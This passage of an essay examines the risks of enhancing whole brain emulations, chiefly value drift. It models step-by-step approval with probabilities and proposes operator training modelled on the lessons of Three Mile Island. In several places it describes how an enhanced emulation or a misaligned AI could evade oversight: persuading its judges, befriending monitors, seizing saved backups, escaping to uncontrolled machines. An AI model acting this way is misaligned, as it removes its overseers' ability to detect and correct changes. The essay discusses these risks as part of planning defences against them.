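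*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo that supplied the 2026 cost estimates, similarly argues that small biochemical differences already alter personality and that making somebody much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. The volunteers who took citalopram put a much higher price on a stranger's pain after a single dose, though nobody was trying to change their values.

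These worries apply less to milder help. Better software and a good education would let Marta's emulation do more without changing the rules of its brain. They would still change the emulation, but in ways people have long experience with. Even andreas allowed that human minds might be built so that intelligence can rise without changing preferences much, but complained that nobody knew whether they were.

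### Small steps and a changing judge

The advocate of emulation wanted to proceed gradually, with extreme caution at every step. Each version of an emulation would change itself a little, according to its best guess at what it wants. The advocate compared this to a first-order approximation, which follows the best local estimate for a short distance and then makes a new estimate.

There are good reasons for this approach. A version that is only slightly less intelligent than its successor can probably follow the successor's reasoning, and a more intelligent version may notice mistakes that an earlier one missed.

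Values can drift because the judge changes with every step. Suppose each version accepts a successor whose values are no more than one unit from its own. After 20 approvals, the latest version could be 20 units from the original Marta. If the changes were in unrelated directions, the typical distance would be √20, or about 4.5 units. If the original Marta judged the total change each time with the same tolerance, the distance could never exceed one unit.

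Operators can keep the original as a judge by starting a copy from the saved state, but she will fall further behind at each step. By the tenth step, she might not understand the enhanced emulation's reasons, and it might be able to talk her into anything. Intermediate versions could explain the later ones to the earlier ones, but then the approval again depends on judges who have changed. Letting earlier versions refuse a change but never order one would help, because a judge who is too cautious would then only delay the project.

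In reply, andreas divided the later steps into two kinds. Some would be like the first and could be just as awful. Others would go towards working out a formal theory of preference, in which case the operators could weigh the values lost in the early enhancement against the benefit of having the theory. This favours enhancing an emulation a little and then stopping.

A later contributor to the same forum proposed a similar plan using the crudest method of enhancement, an evolutionary algorithm. Operators make many randomly altered copies of a brain, keep the most intelligent and repeat. This requires little understanding of the brain, so somebody might well try it early. The contributor suggested leaving long gaps between rounds so the improved minds could look for ways to make the next round safer. Operators might also stop once they had people somewhat more intelligent than any human, and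 have those people work on Friendly AI.

Most random changes to a brain do harm, so each round would create large numbers of psychologically broken copies. The people willing to do this to copies of themselves might not be those most careful about values. Every group with the technology would also have to agree to go slowly, so the contributor preferred a monopoly or heavy regulation to open access. The most likely result would be partly corrupted values, worse than the best that people could achieve but better than extinction. The contributor also thought that something worse than extinction was slightly more likely than with designed AI, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

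Another participant questioned whether intelligence was the right trait to select for. People can become better at solving problems without becoming more reflective about which problems to solve. An algorithm that rewarded only test scores could produce a version of Marta who was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but couldn't see them in her own.

### Twenty steps

Suppose operators plan 20 enhancements, and each is 95% likely to leave Marta's values acceptable by the standard she set before the scan. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them do is

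0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

To have a 95% chance of getting through all 20 steps, the operators would need each one to be 99.74% safe, a failure rate of about one in 390.

Independence means that the result of one step doesn't help predict the next, but real steps would probably share a method. Suppose there is an even chance that the method is sound and every step is safe, and an even chance that it is flawed and each step has a 10% risk. A single step is still 95% safe on average, but the chance of getting through all 20 rises to 56%. If the method is flawed, which operators may not know, their chance is only 12%.

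The risk could also grow as the emulation becomes less like the people the tests were written for. If the risk starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each step, the chance that all 20 steps go well is about 4%.

Gradual enhancement is safer only if small changes are disproportionately safe, or if they make faults easier to find and undo. If operators split each enhancement in two and each half carries half the risk, they have 40 steps, each with a 97.5% chance of success, and the overall chance of success is still 36%. If each half carries only a quarter of the risk, the overall chance rises to 60%.

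Undoing faults makes the biggest difference. Operators can save the emulation before each step, test the new version, and go back and try a different alteration if it fails. Suppose the tests catch a share d of harmful changes and never reject a good one. The chance that an accepted step is good is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05(1 − d))

| Share of harmful changes caught | Chance that all 20 accepted steps are good |
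|---|---|
| none | 36% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

In the lower rows, the tests must catch almost every fault, even though the mind being tested may be more intelligent than the testers and may know what they are looking for. The share of faults caught would probably fall with successive steps. The formula also treats each new attempt as independent of earlier ones, but builders who keep adjusting an alteration until it passes may only be learning how to satisfy the test.

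A fault missed at one inspection may still be found at a later one, so operators should keep every earlier state. If the original Marta had an even chance of noticing a given fault at each inspection, one that appeared at step 5 would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of going unnoticed through the next 15 inspections. But a fault she could not recognise the first time may be just as hard for her to recognise the fifteenth time. Saved states are also useful only if someone wants to restore one. An enhanced emulation that controlled them would judge the change by its altered values and might see nothing to correct, so someone who has not had the enhancement should decide whether to go back.

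The advocate's varied culture can add to this protection, as long as the members do not all receive the same enhancement. Suppose ten groups each use a different method and each has a 36% chance of keeping its values acceptable. The chance that at least one group does is about 99%, but fewer than four are likely to, and an outsider would still have to find out which. Agreement between groups could help identify them, because groups that had drifted in unrelated directions would disagree with one another, while those that had kept their original values would still share whatever they had in common at the start. But agreement would be misleading if something about being enhanced, such as finding ordinary people tediously slow, had pushed most of the groups the same way.

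### Goals that survive self-modification

An emulation that becomes capable enough will have a say in its own enhancement. Reflective stability means keeping one's goals through self-modification. We can expect some of it in any mind that plans ahead, because such a mind judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. If a pill would stop Marta caring about her brother, she would refuse it because she cares about him. But she can refuse only the changes she foresees. She also has goals about her own goals, and may want to be less partial to her family.

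A 2026 post on an AI safety forum gives reasons to doubt that goals will last by default. A highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and learning on that scale deeply changes the mind's basic concepts and ways of thinking as well as its stock of facts. The mind's strong pursuit of its goals also affects everything inside it. So nothing in the mind, including any restraint its makers added, stays the same unless something keeps it that way. Anyone who wants a particular goal to last has to know what can last under those conditions, and the goal must work in a way that preserves itself.

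The author considered a possible counterexample, a program that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. Its beliefs change constantly, but the rules stay the same. The author replied that a mind that keeps growing will eventually overturn any structure an observer took to be fundamental. The program might, for instance, rewrite itself until the hypotheses it actually reasoned with were no longer the ones stored under that name. One reader found it hard to believe that an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Another said the middle steps of the argument were too unclear to analyse. The author admitted to having no idea what happens in the long run, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable.

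The argument is probably too strong for modest enhancements. People learn physics or change religion and still love their brothers, partly because learning does not rebuild the older circuits that attach them to their families. An emulation that could edit those circuits would lose that protection. A mind could also become stable at a bad time, since stability preserves whatever values it has at that point. Stabilizing early would make Marta's mistakes permanent, and stabilizing late would make the results of drift permanent.

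In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant thought this was asking too much. Every generation hands the world to the next without knowing what it will decide, and nobody says we have failed unless we solve reflective stability for future humans. We try to leave them with good dispositions and some ability to cooperate. The participant thought the same applied to a very capable AI with a good disposition, and that its unexpected decisions should not count as a failure.

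That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to know every future decision in advance, but it works less well for an enhanced emulation. Each new human generation has much the same kind of brain as the last, and its members have roughly equal power to restrain each other. Operators who enhance Marta's emulation would alter the brain that supports her good disposition and reduce other people's ability to stop her.

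Another participant in the forum discussion said that most people working on AI safety seem to rely on humans staying in charge of how an AI updates its goals and beliefs. Operators could apply the same rule to emulations by requiring outside approval for every alteration. This would give people a chance to object while they could still understand what had changed, though it would not make the emulation's goals stable.

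### Unenhanced emulations as researchers

Operators who choose to wait could put unenhanced emulations to work on the missing theory of values. Salamon and Shulman made the fullest case for this. In Salamon's account, neither a world with emulations nor the world before them is stable. Human researchers who can design a general AI could do it faster as emulations, so each world eventually leads to a controlled or uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence, to lasting totalitarianism, or to extinction. She thought that passing through emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

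One reason was the time it could buy. The United States, she said, was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a race towards AI had a similar lead, reached emulation first and could run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have

4 × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

to design safety measures before anyone caught up. People also know roughly how humans behave, so they could prepare rules and institutions for emulations in advance. A minor benefit would be that emulations speed up along with the computers they run on. An AI program would therefore not seem to get faster from year to year, which might make it easier for them to keep track of their experiments. The same fact has a cost, since an experiment that occupied a computer for one day would keep a researcher at that speed waiting for almost three subjective years. The extra time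 is worth most for work that needs only thought.

Speed matters because waiting is risky too. Suppose the theory needs 20 years of consecutive thought, and each calendar year brings a 5% chance that somebody releases a dangerous AI. Biological researchers would have a 36% chance of finishing in time, the same chance as for the 20 unchecked enhancements. Emulations running at five times human speed would need four calendar years and have an 81% chance. At 1,000 times human speed, they would need about a week, and the risk from rivals would almost disappear.

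The calculation assumes that people of ordinary intelligence can find the theory. A participant in the discussion of evolutionary enhancement thought it would be a lucky coincidence if human intelligence were just enough to build a Friendly AI. We did not evolve for this purpose, and there are probably many levels of ability above ours. If so, 4,000 years of unenhanced work might produce a vast literature without finding an answer. Others expected extra intelligence to help even if it was not necessary, because making AI safe looks like a harder intellectual problem than making it powerful. Nobody can tell beforehand which view is right, but operators could begin with unenhanced researchers and consider enhancement only if the work stalled, since starting with enhancement would be much harder to undo.

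The critic also warned that faster minds could help build dangerous AI as well as Friendly AI. Likewise, the participant who compared AI to future generations expected that making biological humans more intelligent would improve research on both and leave everyone in a similar position.

### Faster computers and stolen emulations

A long lead in subjective time requires computers much more powerful than the first emulation needs, and those computers would also make emulation's arrival more abrupt for everyone else. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Early, slow emulations would give governments time to adapt, but they could not do 4,000 years of research in four years.

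They also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start, though they considered this prediction weaker. A larger first group might be harder for one person to dominate, but the operators would have more minds whose workings they could not explain.

Much of the danger depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg judged emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, and more likely to upset the balance between countries if thieves can easily steal it. Openly published research and software would make emulation safer if the computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are deeply insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness.

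A single theft could undo an operator's decision to wait, because a thief with Marta's saved state could enhance her as recklessly as they liked. She would still remember agreeing to careful work on human values, and might believe for a while that she was doing it.

### What the research would give to AI builders

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and she thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. More money might speed up the work, but progress in all three fields would also help people build AI modelled on the brain. Such an AI could use the brain's methods of learning without having a human upbringing or human feelings.

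*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this worry, arguing that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem of whole brain emulation would do harm. Brain science advances piecemeal, so researchers will be able to emulate useful parts of the brain long before they can emulate a person, and the author expects AI companies to use those parts. The author would still welcome a true human emulation, and thinks it might prevent an AI catastrophe if it carefully made itself more intelligent. It might damage its values by accident or be corrupted by power, but the author thinks the danger from AI is great enough to justify the risk.

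Machine learning could make this worse. If researchers do not know how a type of neuron changes over hours, they can train software to fill the gap until the whole system performs well. Finding something that works is much easier than finding out what the human brain does. A system built this way might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily stranger as it learned. A participant in an earlier discussion made this point by asking what everybody would be doing with decades of expensive brain data before the first complete emulation of a person ran.

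One counterargument is that neuroscience has so far contributed little to AI. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This conflicts with the essay less than it seems to, because the memo extrapolates from past influence, while the essay attributes that weak influence to neuroscience not having got very far, and warns about a project that comes close to succeeding. Some people are already betting on a larger contribution. According to the essay, the company Flourish has $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm", although it is not trying to copy anyone.

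The participant who raised the comparison with future generations agreed about projects that aim at a full emulation, but defended mapping the brain's wiring. In this view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method, which small studies can already investigate. Our innate drives, including loneliness and compassion, come from a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own specific job. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries. A complete wiring map could show which groups to study first. AI companies also do not need knowledge of human drives to build a powerful system.

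The essay leaves open whether a wiring map alone would help AI builders. The participant also works on which goals to give an AI, rather than how to make it pursue them. According to the essay, that research is probably safe but unlikely to solve the main problem, because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, and therefore what keeps goals stable as intelligence grows. A wiring map could still help operators with less ambitious aims. If they knew which circuits supported Marta's affection for her brother, they could avoid altering them, or at least check them after each enhancement.

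### If AI gets there first

Most of the case for waiting assumes that emulation comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning designed AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulation probably won't come first. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while human emulation looks much further away at current funding levels. Another commentator thought emulation was very unlikely to come first, even with advocacy and targeted funding.

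AGI would speed up emulation, but some of the work is physical and has to happen in order. Researchers must work out how neurons behave, test the result on whole mouse brains, and only then scan a person. Neurons grown for experiments need months to mature, and the chemical preparation of a human brain takes weeks however many machines are available. The memo puts the total at about six months if everything works the first time and more than a year on more realistic assumptions. More money could speed up the work before AGI, but the author does not expect anyone to spend as much on brains as companies now spend on AI.

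The first emulations would also be a poor source of extra research time. On the memo's hardware, they would run at one to five times human speed, because thousands of chips must exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Salamon's four-year lead would then give each emulation at most 20 subjective years. The memo projects computing power equivalent to 100 million H100 chips worldwide by the end of 2027, and 1% of that could run about 50 emulations. Running all 50 at top speed for four years would provide 1,000 person-years of life for about $70 billion, while 1,000 person-years of work by human researchers at $200 an hour would cost around $400 million. The emulations' only advantage would be that each could think about the problem for 20 subjective years in a row.

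AI would probably be cheaper than either, so the memo concludes that an emulation is worth having only where the work specifically needs a human. It casts doubt on even those uses, because slightly wrong learning rules might produce somebody who is in effect drunk or insane. To study human values, researchers can question living people or use language models, which have already learned from a great deal of human moral writing. Language models are a better guide to opinions than to conduct. When Park and colleagues gave a language model people's interviews, it predicted their survey answers fairly well but their choices about money less well.

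The memo finds the best remaining case in a world that has agreed to pause AI development. Emulations would then have no AI competitors and could use the pause to work on safety, if they arrived before it collapsed. Suppose the pause has a constant monthly risk h of collapsing and emulation takes T months. Getting there Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed in those last Δ months, and the chance of that is about

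hΔe^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save about 0.3 months. With T = 12, the greatest possible benefit is 0.3/(12 × 2.718), or 0.9 percentage points. The memo gives only a 1% chance that such a pause exists and emulations are useful, so it rates the investment as probably not cost-effective.

The author acknowledges that these figures are rough, and they measure only the value of making emulation arrive sooner. Preparing people to handle emulation well could be worthwhile even if nobody should speed up its arrival.

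Salamon briefly raised another possible sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI helps to create emulations, which then help to design a better AGI. If the memo's forecast is right, Marta's emulation would most likely come about this way. AI systems would trace her neurons, work out her learning rules and perhaps propose the first enhancements. The operators would have to decide how far to trust those systems before they had an emulation to consult, and an AI with different values could change Marta's in ways that no human tester would find.

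## Training the people who run emulations

Whether an engineer or an AI system proposes a change to Marta's emulation, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Both sides in 2010 agreed that the people who make such decisions must understand how values can be lost. The argument seems to be:

1. Operators make choices that can change an emulation's values.
2. The harm may be invisible at first and irreversible later.
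3. Someone who pursues only ordinary engineering goals, such as a stable and productive emulation, will not discover it.
4. Operators must therefore understand how values can be lost.

### Whether the premises hold

The claim about operators' choices is the easiest to defend. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a brain's structure alone leaves many of a model's parameters undetermined, so a builder who picks a learning rate may be deciding how readily Marta's emulation takes to gambling. Staff who run the emulation decide how much of its time goes to work and which states to save. But a technician who cuts tissue according to a fixed protocol decides very little, because whoever wrote the protocol made the choices. The duty to understand should therefore be heavier for operators who make more of these choices.

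The case for training depends on there being harmful changes in values that trained people would notice and untrained people would miss. If no test could reveal a change, training would be pointless. The Parkinson's drugs provide a good example. A doctor who knows about the side effects will ask whether the patient has started gambling, while one who doesn't may ask only about the tremor.

Most changes to a single emulation are reversible, because operators can restore a saved state. A change becomes permanent if someone overwrites the last good saved state, if copies escape to computers the operators don't control, or if the altered emulations take charge of the backups. Mistakes in the scan are also permanent when the scan destroys the brain. Much of what operators need to learn is how to recognise these situations in advance.

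Whether the premise about engineering goals holds depends on which goals the engineers choose. Koene (2025) argues in *From Structure to Self* that the test of an emulation depends on its purpose, and that one built for medical use should show both cognitive ability and a preserved sense of self. Marta's emulation could have both and still care less about her brother, but a project could easily add values to its goals. Engineers would probably overlook the problem if nobody told them about it, but nothing about engineering prevents them from detecting it.

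Operators need to understand the reasons behind a procedure so that they can catch faults nobody foresaw. A few experts could write the sealed questions, staged choices and stopping rules into a procedure that everyone else follows without knowing the reasons. This would be cheaper than training everyone, but it would catch only the faults the experts had foreseen.

### Three Mile Island

No emulation operators exist yet, so the evidence has to come from other occupations. The best-documented case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Operators judged how much water was in the system by a gauge that had been a good guide in normal running. This time the gauge showed the level rising, even though the pressure was falling. They concluded there was too much water and cut back the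 emergency supply, and part of the core melted. An operator who judges an emulation by its output or survey score could make the same sort of mistake.

A presidential commission found that inadequate training contributed significantly to the accident's seriousness. The company's training met the official standard, and its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. But the course gave too little attention to the principles of reactor safety. The simulator did not prepare operators for several failures at once, and it could not reproduce a rising water level with falling pressure. The company left the content to instructors who had no more formal education than their students. The manufacturer ran part of the training, but its instructors had little contact with the people who designed the plant.

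An emulation project could fail in the same way. Its staff might get excellent marks in a course on consent, computer security and privacy without ever having seen a case in which an emulation's work improved while its attachments faded.

The rules at the time also let candidates who failed the section on emergency procedures pass on their overall average. Suppose an examination for emulation operators has five equal sections and a pass mark of 70%. Someone who scores 85% in four sections and 20% in the one on value drift averages 72% and passes. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require 80% overall and at least 70% in each section, which would exclude that candidate.

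### Informing a regulator and training an operator

The original demand in 2010 was for a well-informed regulator. In one sense, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was well informed before the Three Mile Island accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment failures, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

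Even a regulator that took value drift seriously would usually be too removed from daily operations to prevent it. Marta's emulation runs at five times human speed, so it lives through 40 hours in an eight-hour shift and five months between monthly reports. A regulator can decide what evidence a project must produce before it scans anyone, but only the operator can refuse to overwrite a saved state during a shift. Operators also need the regulator, because an employer in a hurry may not pay for good training or listen to those who have had it.

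American licensing became stricter after the accident. A 1982 act of Congress directed the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and examinations. An operator's licence now lasts six years, and operators must take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. The industry also created its own institute to inspect plants and accredit their training. No American power reactor has since had a comparable accident, but equipment, procedures and the sharing of information also improved, so nobody can say how much training contributed.

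The comparison also has limits. Engineers knew the physics of reactors, so the instructors could have taught what the operators needed, but nobody has a comparable theory of human values. The core of a failing reactor can melt within hours, whereas an emulation's values may take years to change. Unlike a reactor, an emulation could also befriend the people who watch it or talk them out of their suspicions. But its operators can restore an earlier state and try again, which the staff at Three Mile Island could not do.

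### Whether ethics courses change conduct

Research-ethics courses are closer in subject, and researchers have evaluated many of them. In 2009 Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues found sizeable benefits in a meta-analysis of 66 studies with 10,069 participants, with better results from recent courses than from older ones. But these evaluations mostly measured what people knew or how they reasoned about written cases.

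There is much less evidence about conduct. In a 2016 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Ana Marušić and colleagues found 31 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with 9,571 participants in total, but the studies were too different to combine. The reviewers rated the evidence on whether training reduces research misconduct as very low in quality and considered the effect uncertain. They found low-quality evidence that training can reduce plagiarism, especially if it includes practical exercises and software that compares texts.

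An emulation project therefore shouldn't count on a lecture course to change what its staff do. Practice with feedback looks more promising, though plagiarism is unusually easy to give feedback on, because an instructor can show a student the copied passage.

The training also has a different purpose from ethics courses. People who fabricate data generally know that they shouldn't, so explaining the rules again may not help. An operator who approves a damaged emulation may not have noticed the damage. Teaching operators to notice it is more like teaching doctors to read X-rays, and weak results from ethics courses do not show that it would fail. Those results are more relevant to operators who notice a problem and are tempted to ignore it.

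### What the field teaches now

The field has started to write ethical guidance, but the guidance barely covers value preservation. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on whole brain emulation from data collection to ethics, began its ethics framework partly because people had often considered the ethics of AI only after it was deployed (*Carboncopies Connect*, 2025). The framework examines researchers' responsibilities over time, access to the technology, patients' informed consent and the effects on society.

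The Carboncopies Foundation's online summary, *Ethics Framework*, has four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. It doesn't mention preserving values or training operators. The identity theme includes psychological continuity, but that can survive a great change in values. Value drift would fit better under safety, where the foundation wants developers to anticipate failures and set up oversight before they need it. The framework is open to public comment, so anyone could propose this addition now.

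Carboncopies also offers "educational and training resources". Its *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* lists neuroethics journals, a collection of essays on uploaded minds and a description of Hanson's book about a society of emulations. According to the description, emulations would reject many of the values people now hold dear. A reader would learn that a society's values might change, but not how to check an individual emulation's values. The page also has a form for reporting ethical concerns, which the foundation's ethics team reviews. Emulation projects would benefit from a similar system, because a junior operator who distrusts her manager needs someone else to report concerns to.

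*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the ethical issues and their implications for responsible policy. Its abstract covers the uncertain moral status of animal emulations, a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them, and the development and use of human emulations, but does not mention value preservation or operator training. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as its original, and giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. He also warned that people might copy, erase or edit human emulations.

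Since editing an emulation can change its values, Sandberg's concerns overlap with the demand of 2010. But protecting an emulation from unwanted treatment differs from preserving its values. Marta's emulation might welcome a change that Marta would have hated. The rights proposed for emulations in the Gizmodo article show how the two aims can conflict. A right not to have one's code altered without consent would prevent some damage, but it could also prevent builders from repairing a copying error. A right to conceal one's mental states would rule out much of the checking, and a right to unrestricted access to one's own code could make it easier to change oneself carelessly. An operator would need to understand both aims to see when they conflict.

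### Who needs to know what

The syllabus and examination question below are invented examples that no organisation uses. Everyone would first learn the difference between growth and drift, the main ways values can change unnoticed, and the moments after which nobody can undo a change. Each group would then practise its own tasks.

| Role | Choices that could affect values | What they must be able to do |
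|---|---|---|
| Scanning staff | which proteins to stain, how to treat damaged tissue | explain which missing data could affect feeling or learning; record every gap; refuse to start before the record of the person's values is complete |
| Model builders | parameters the scan leaves open | find a planted fault in a learning rule; tell it from a signalling fault; report every failed build |
| Run-time staff | workload, company, when to save or reset | compare an emulation with its own normal variation; tell tiredness from lasting change; pause a run |
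| Those who approve enhancements | which altered version goes ahead | write down in advance what would make them refuse; compare each version with the original; admit when no test can settle the matter |
| Regulators | which projects may start or continue | read raw results as well as summaries; count how fast each lineage is growing; order a stop |
| Supervising emulations | which work and changes to approve in others | do everything run-time staff can do; accept regular comparison with their own saved state; stand aside when the case concerns their own copies |

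A regulator doesn't need to know how to repair a synapse model, and scanning staff don't need to judge whether someone's loyalties have changed. But managers who can overrule either group should pass the same tests as that group. At Three Mile Island, the station manager and the unit superintendent did not have to hold the licence that their senior operators needed. There was also no formal training programme for auxiliary operators whose tasks could affect the reactor's power level. The emulation project should therefore also train the people who adjust schedules and storage.

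Builders also have reason to be careful with failed emulations, because a model that is wrong in one respect may still be a person. Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems for this reason. Builders who treat each failure as a broken program would probably be more inclined to try again before asking what went wrong.

Emulations are the most tempting choice of supervisor because no other operator could keep up with a fast emulation, but they may drift in the same direction as the emulations they watch. If both had lived for decades in the same virtual city, a supervisor might find nothing odd in a change that would have shocked them both at the start. Training can warn a supervisor about this drift, but she cannot correct for it alone, so someone else should compare her with her saved state.

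Operators would also need regular practice. Suppose a serious fault occurs on average once every five years, and an operator stays for three. The chance that she never sees one is

e^(−3/5) ≈ 55%

Instructors could plant one fault a month in the records an operator reviews. Over three years she would see 36 faults, and the project would know what share she caught. The instructors should alter copies of the records, not the emulation itself, because planting a fault such as a compulsion to gamble in the emulation would harm the emulated person.

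Builders need something closer to a working brain. Carboncopies reports that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons. Its answer is to create synthetic brains whose workings are known and test whether researchers' methods can recover those workings. Instructors could do the same by changing one learning rule in a synthetic brain and asking trainees to find it. A simple synthetic brain would have no loyalties for a fault to damage, so this exercise would teach trainees to trace faults but not to judge how much those faults matter.

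### An examination question

A candidate for a run-time post might face the following case.

*A copy of Marta has spent eight subjective months drafting contracts. Her output has risen by 25% since the fourth month, and she makes fewer mistakes. On the 150-question survey she matches Marta's original answers on 118, close to the 120 that Marta herself matched after two weeks. She says she has never been happier. In her first months she wrote to her brother and her old friends about ten times a month, but last month she wrote once. When a friend's father died, she took six days to send a polite reply. A client wants to save her present state tonight and start 200 copies from it. You are on duty. What do you do?*

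A bad answer would be:

*"I approve the copies. Her survey score is normal, her work has improved and she is content. Her friendships are her own business. I make a note to look at them again in the annual review."*

The facts in this answer are correct, but the candidate relied on indicators that could all look good even if something had gone wrong. The survey has few questions about friends, so a large change there would barely affect the total. Her contentment is also weak evidence, because she would probably approve of her current priorities whatever had produced them. The candidate also agreed to the copying, the one step that would be hard to reverse, because the 200 copies would soon have different lives.

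A good answer would be:

*"I refuse the copies tonight and tell the client why. I keep her present state and make sure that nobody overwrites the old one. I do not reset her, because that would end her and destroy the evidence. I tell someone outside the production team.*

*Then I look for ordinary explanations. I check whether her schedule leaves time for letters, whether her friends have stopped writing first, and whether anyone has altered the model since month four. I talk to her about her friends and offer her two weeks off. I also give her some choices in which helping a friend costs her money, and compare them with the choices Marta made before the scan.*

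*If she starts writing again once she has time, I shorten her hours and recommend that nobody copies her tired state. If she doesn't, I compare her with copies of Marta who have done other jobs. I also check Marta's instructions, in case she said she would welcome this change. Until we know the cause, I would let this copy carry on but not multiply."*

The examiner should mark the reasoning more than the conclusion. The cause should be overwork or a quarrel that the friends started in some versions of the case, and a fault in the learning rules in others, so that candidates don't learn that the right answer is always drift. A candidate who resets the emulation immediately should fail, even though resetting might look like the cautious choice.

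### Four objections

People can learn to recognise a fault before anyone can fully explain it, so a course for operators doesn't have to wait for the theory of values that enhancement would require. Doctors who prescribe dopamine agonists can ask patients about gambling without a complete theory of how the drugs cause it. Operators can likewise learn the known ways that values change, how much a person normally varies and when to stop.

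The greater danger is that instructors would teach one disputed definition as if it were settled. If staff learned that every change is damage, they would reset people who had only matured, while learning that people usually endorse how they change would lead them to stop questioning changes. The course should therefore cover the disagreement and include cases on which experts are divided. The objection is strongest for staff who approve enhancements. Where no test can show whether an enhanced Marta still has her values, training can only help them recognise this and refuse approval.

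Knowledge is also of little use to someone who can't act on it. Suppose an untrained operator notices 30% of harmful changes and a trained one notices 80%. Suppose also that operators get the run stopped 10% of the time if they have to persuade a manager, and 90% of the time if they can stop it themselves. The share of harmful changes they stop would be:

| | Must persuade a manager | Can stop the run |
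|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 27% |
| Trained | 8% | 72% |

On these invented figures, if operators can have only one, the authority to stop a run is worth more than training. In practice they need both, because untrained operators would also stop many harmless runs, and at $40,000 an hour their managers would soon take that authority away.

Operators could have different levels of authority for different actions. Any operator on duty should be able to pause an emulation or block copying alone. Pausing makes the emulation lose time with the people outside, but it does not damage her mind. Resetting or deleting her is much more serious and should require a second person from another team. Employers also need to protect operators who stop a run and turn out to be wrong, or the next operator will let a doubtful case through.

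The third objection is that trained staff could misuse what they learn. Someone who knows which fault in a learning rule makes an emulation more obedient without lowering her survey score can cause that fault deliberately. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, mentions the related fear that a person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone who does not have that person's interests at heart. Good training would also make it easier for such a controller to misuse the emulation.

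People should be taught what their own jobs require. Run-time staff need to recognise the signs of a fault, but only a few builders need to know how to cause one, and nobody who builds emulations should see the sealed tests in advance. The drawback is that operators who understand causes will cope better with surprises. Keeping everyone ignorant also would not stop a determined ruler who had access to emulations, which he would need much more than training. He could find out how to produce loyal copies by trying alterations and resetting the copies that were not loyal.

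Finally, training cannot reach people who refuse it, and untrained groups will probably run emulations once the technology spreads. Suppose ten groups run emulations, an untrained group has a 20% chance of a disaster each year, and a trained one has a 1% chance. If none of them has training, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If nine have it and one does not, the chance is

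1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.8) ≈ 27%

Training the tenth group as well would reduce the total danger to about 10%. Partial training is therefore worthwhile, but the untrained group accounts for most of the remaining danger. With a hundred untrained groups, even excellent training for the first ten would barely reduce the total.

So the time to train people is before emulation spreads, while running an emulation still takes thousands of chips and only a few groups can afford it. Those groups could also build some of what they know into the software, which could keep the first saved state by default and refuse to copy an emulation that has missed its checks. These features would help a careless group that never took the course, but a malicious group would remove them.

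### Licensing, review and limits on access

Other safeguards deal with some of the problems that training leaves. A licence gives operators something to lose and lets a regulator exclude someone who has repeatedly ignored warnings. But licensing works only as well as the examination behind it, as Three Mile Island showed. Independent reviewers don't depend on the project's success, so they may refuse what an ambitious team would approve. But they are slower, and they see only what the project shows them. Limits on access work even against people who have no interest in preserving anyone's values, but they don't prevent honest mistakes by authorised staff, and they fail once somebody steals a copy of the emulation.

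Reviewers who have all taken the same course may share its blind spots. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same change 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But if half of what each one misses is a kind of change the course never taught them to see, they both miss that 10%, plus about another 1% by chance, or 11% in all. A second reviewer with the same background is still useful, but a psychologist from elsewhere, or Marta's brother, might be more useful.

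The same reasoning applies to institutions. One philosopher has argued that protecting vulnerable emulations depends more on well-designed institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing bodies are more likely to succeed than a single central one. Competing reviewers could expose one another's mistakes. But if projects could choose their own reviewer, they might choose the most lenient, and competition between emulation projects is one of the ways values could be lost. It would be safer to have several reviewers and let someone other than the project assign each case.

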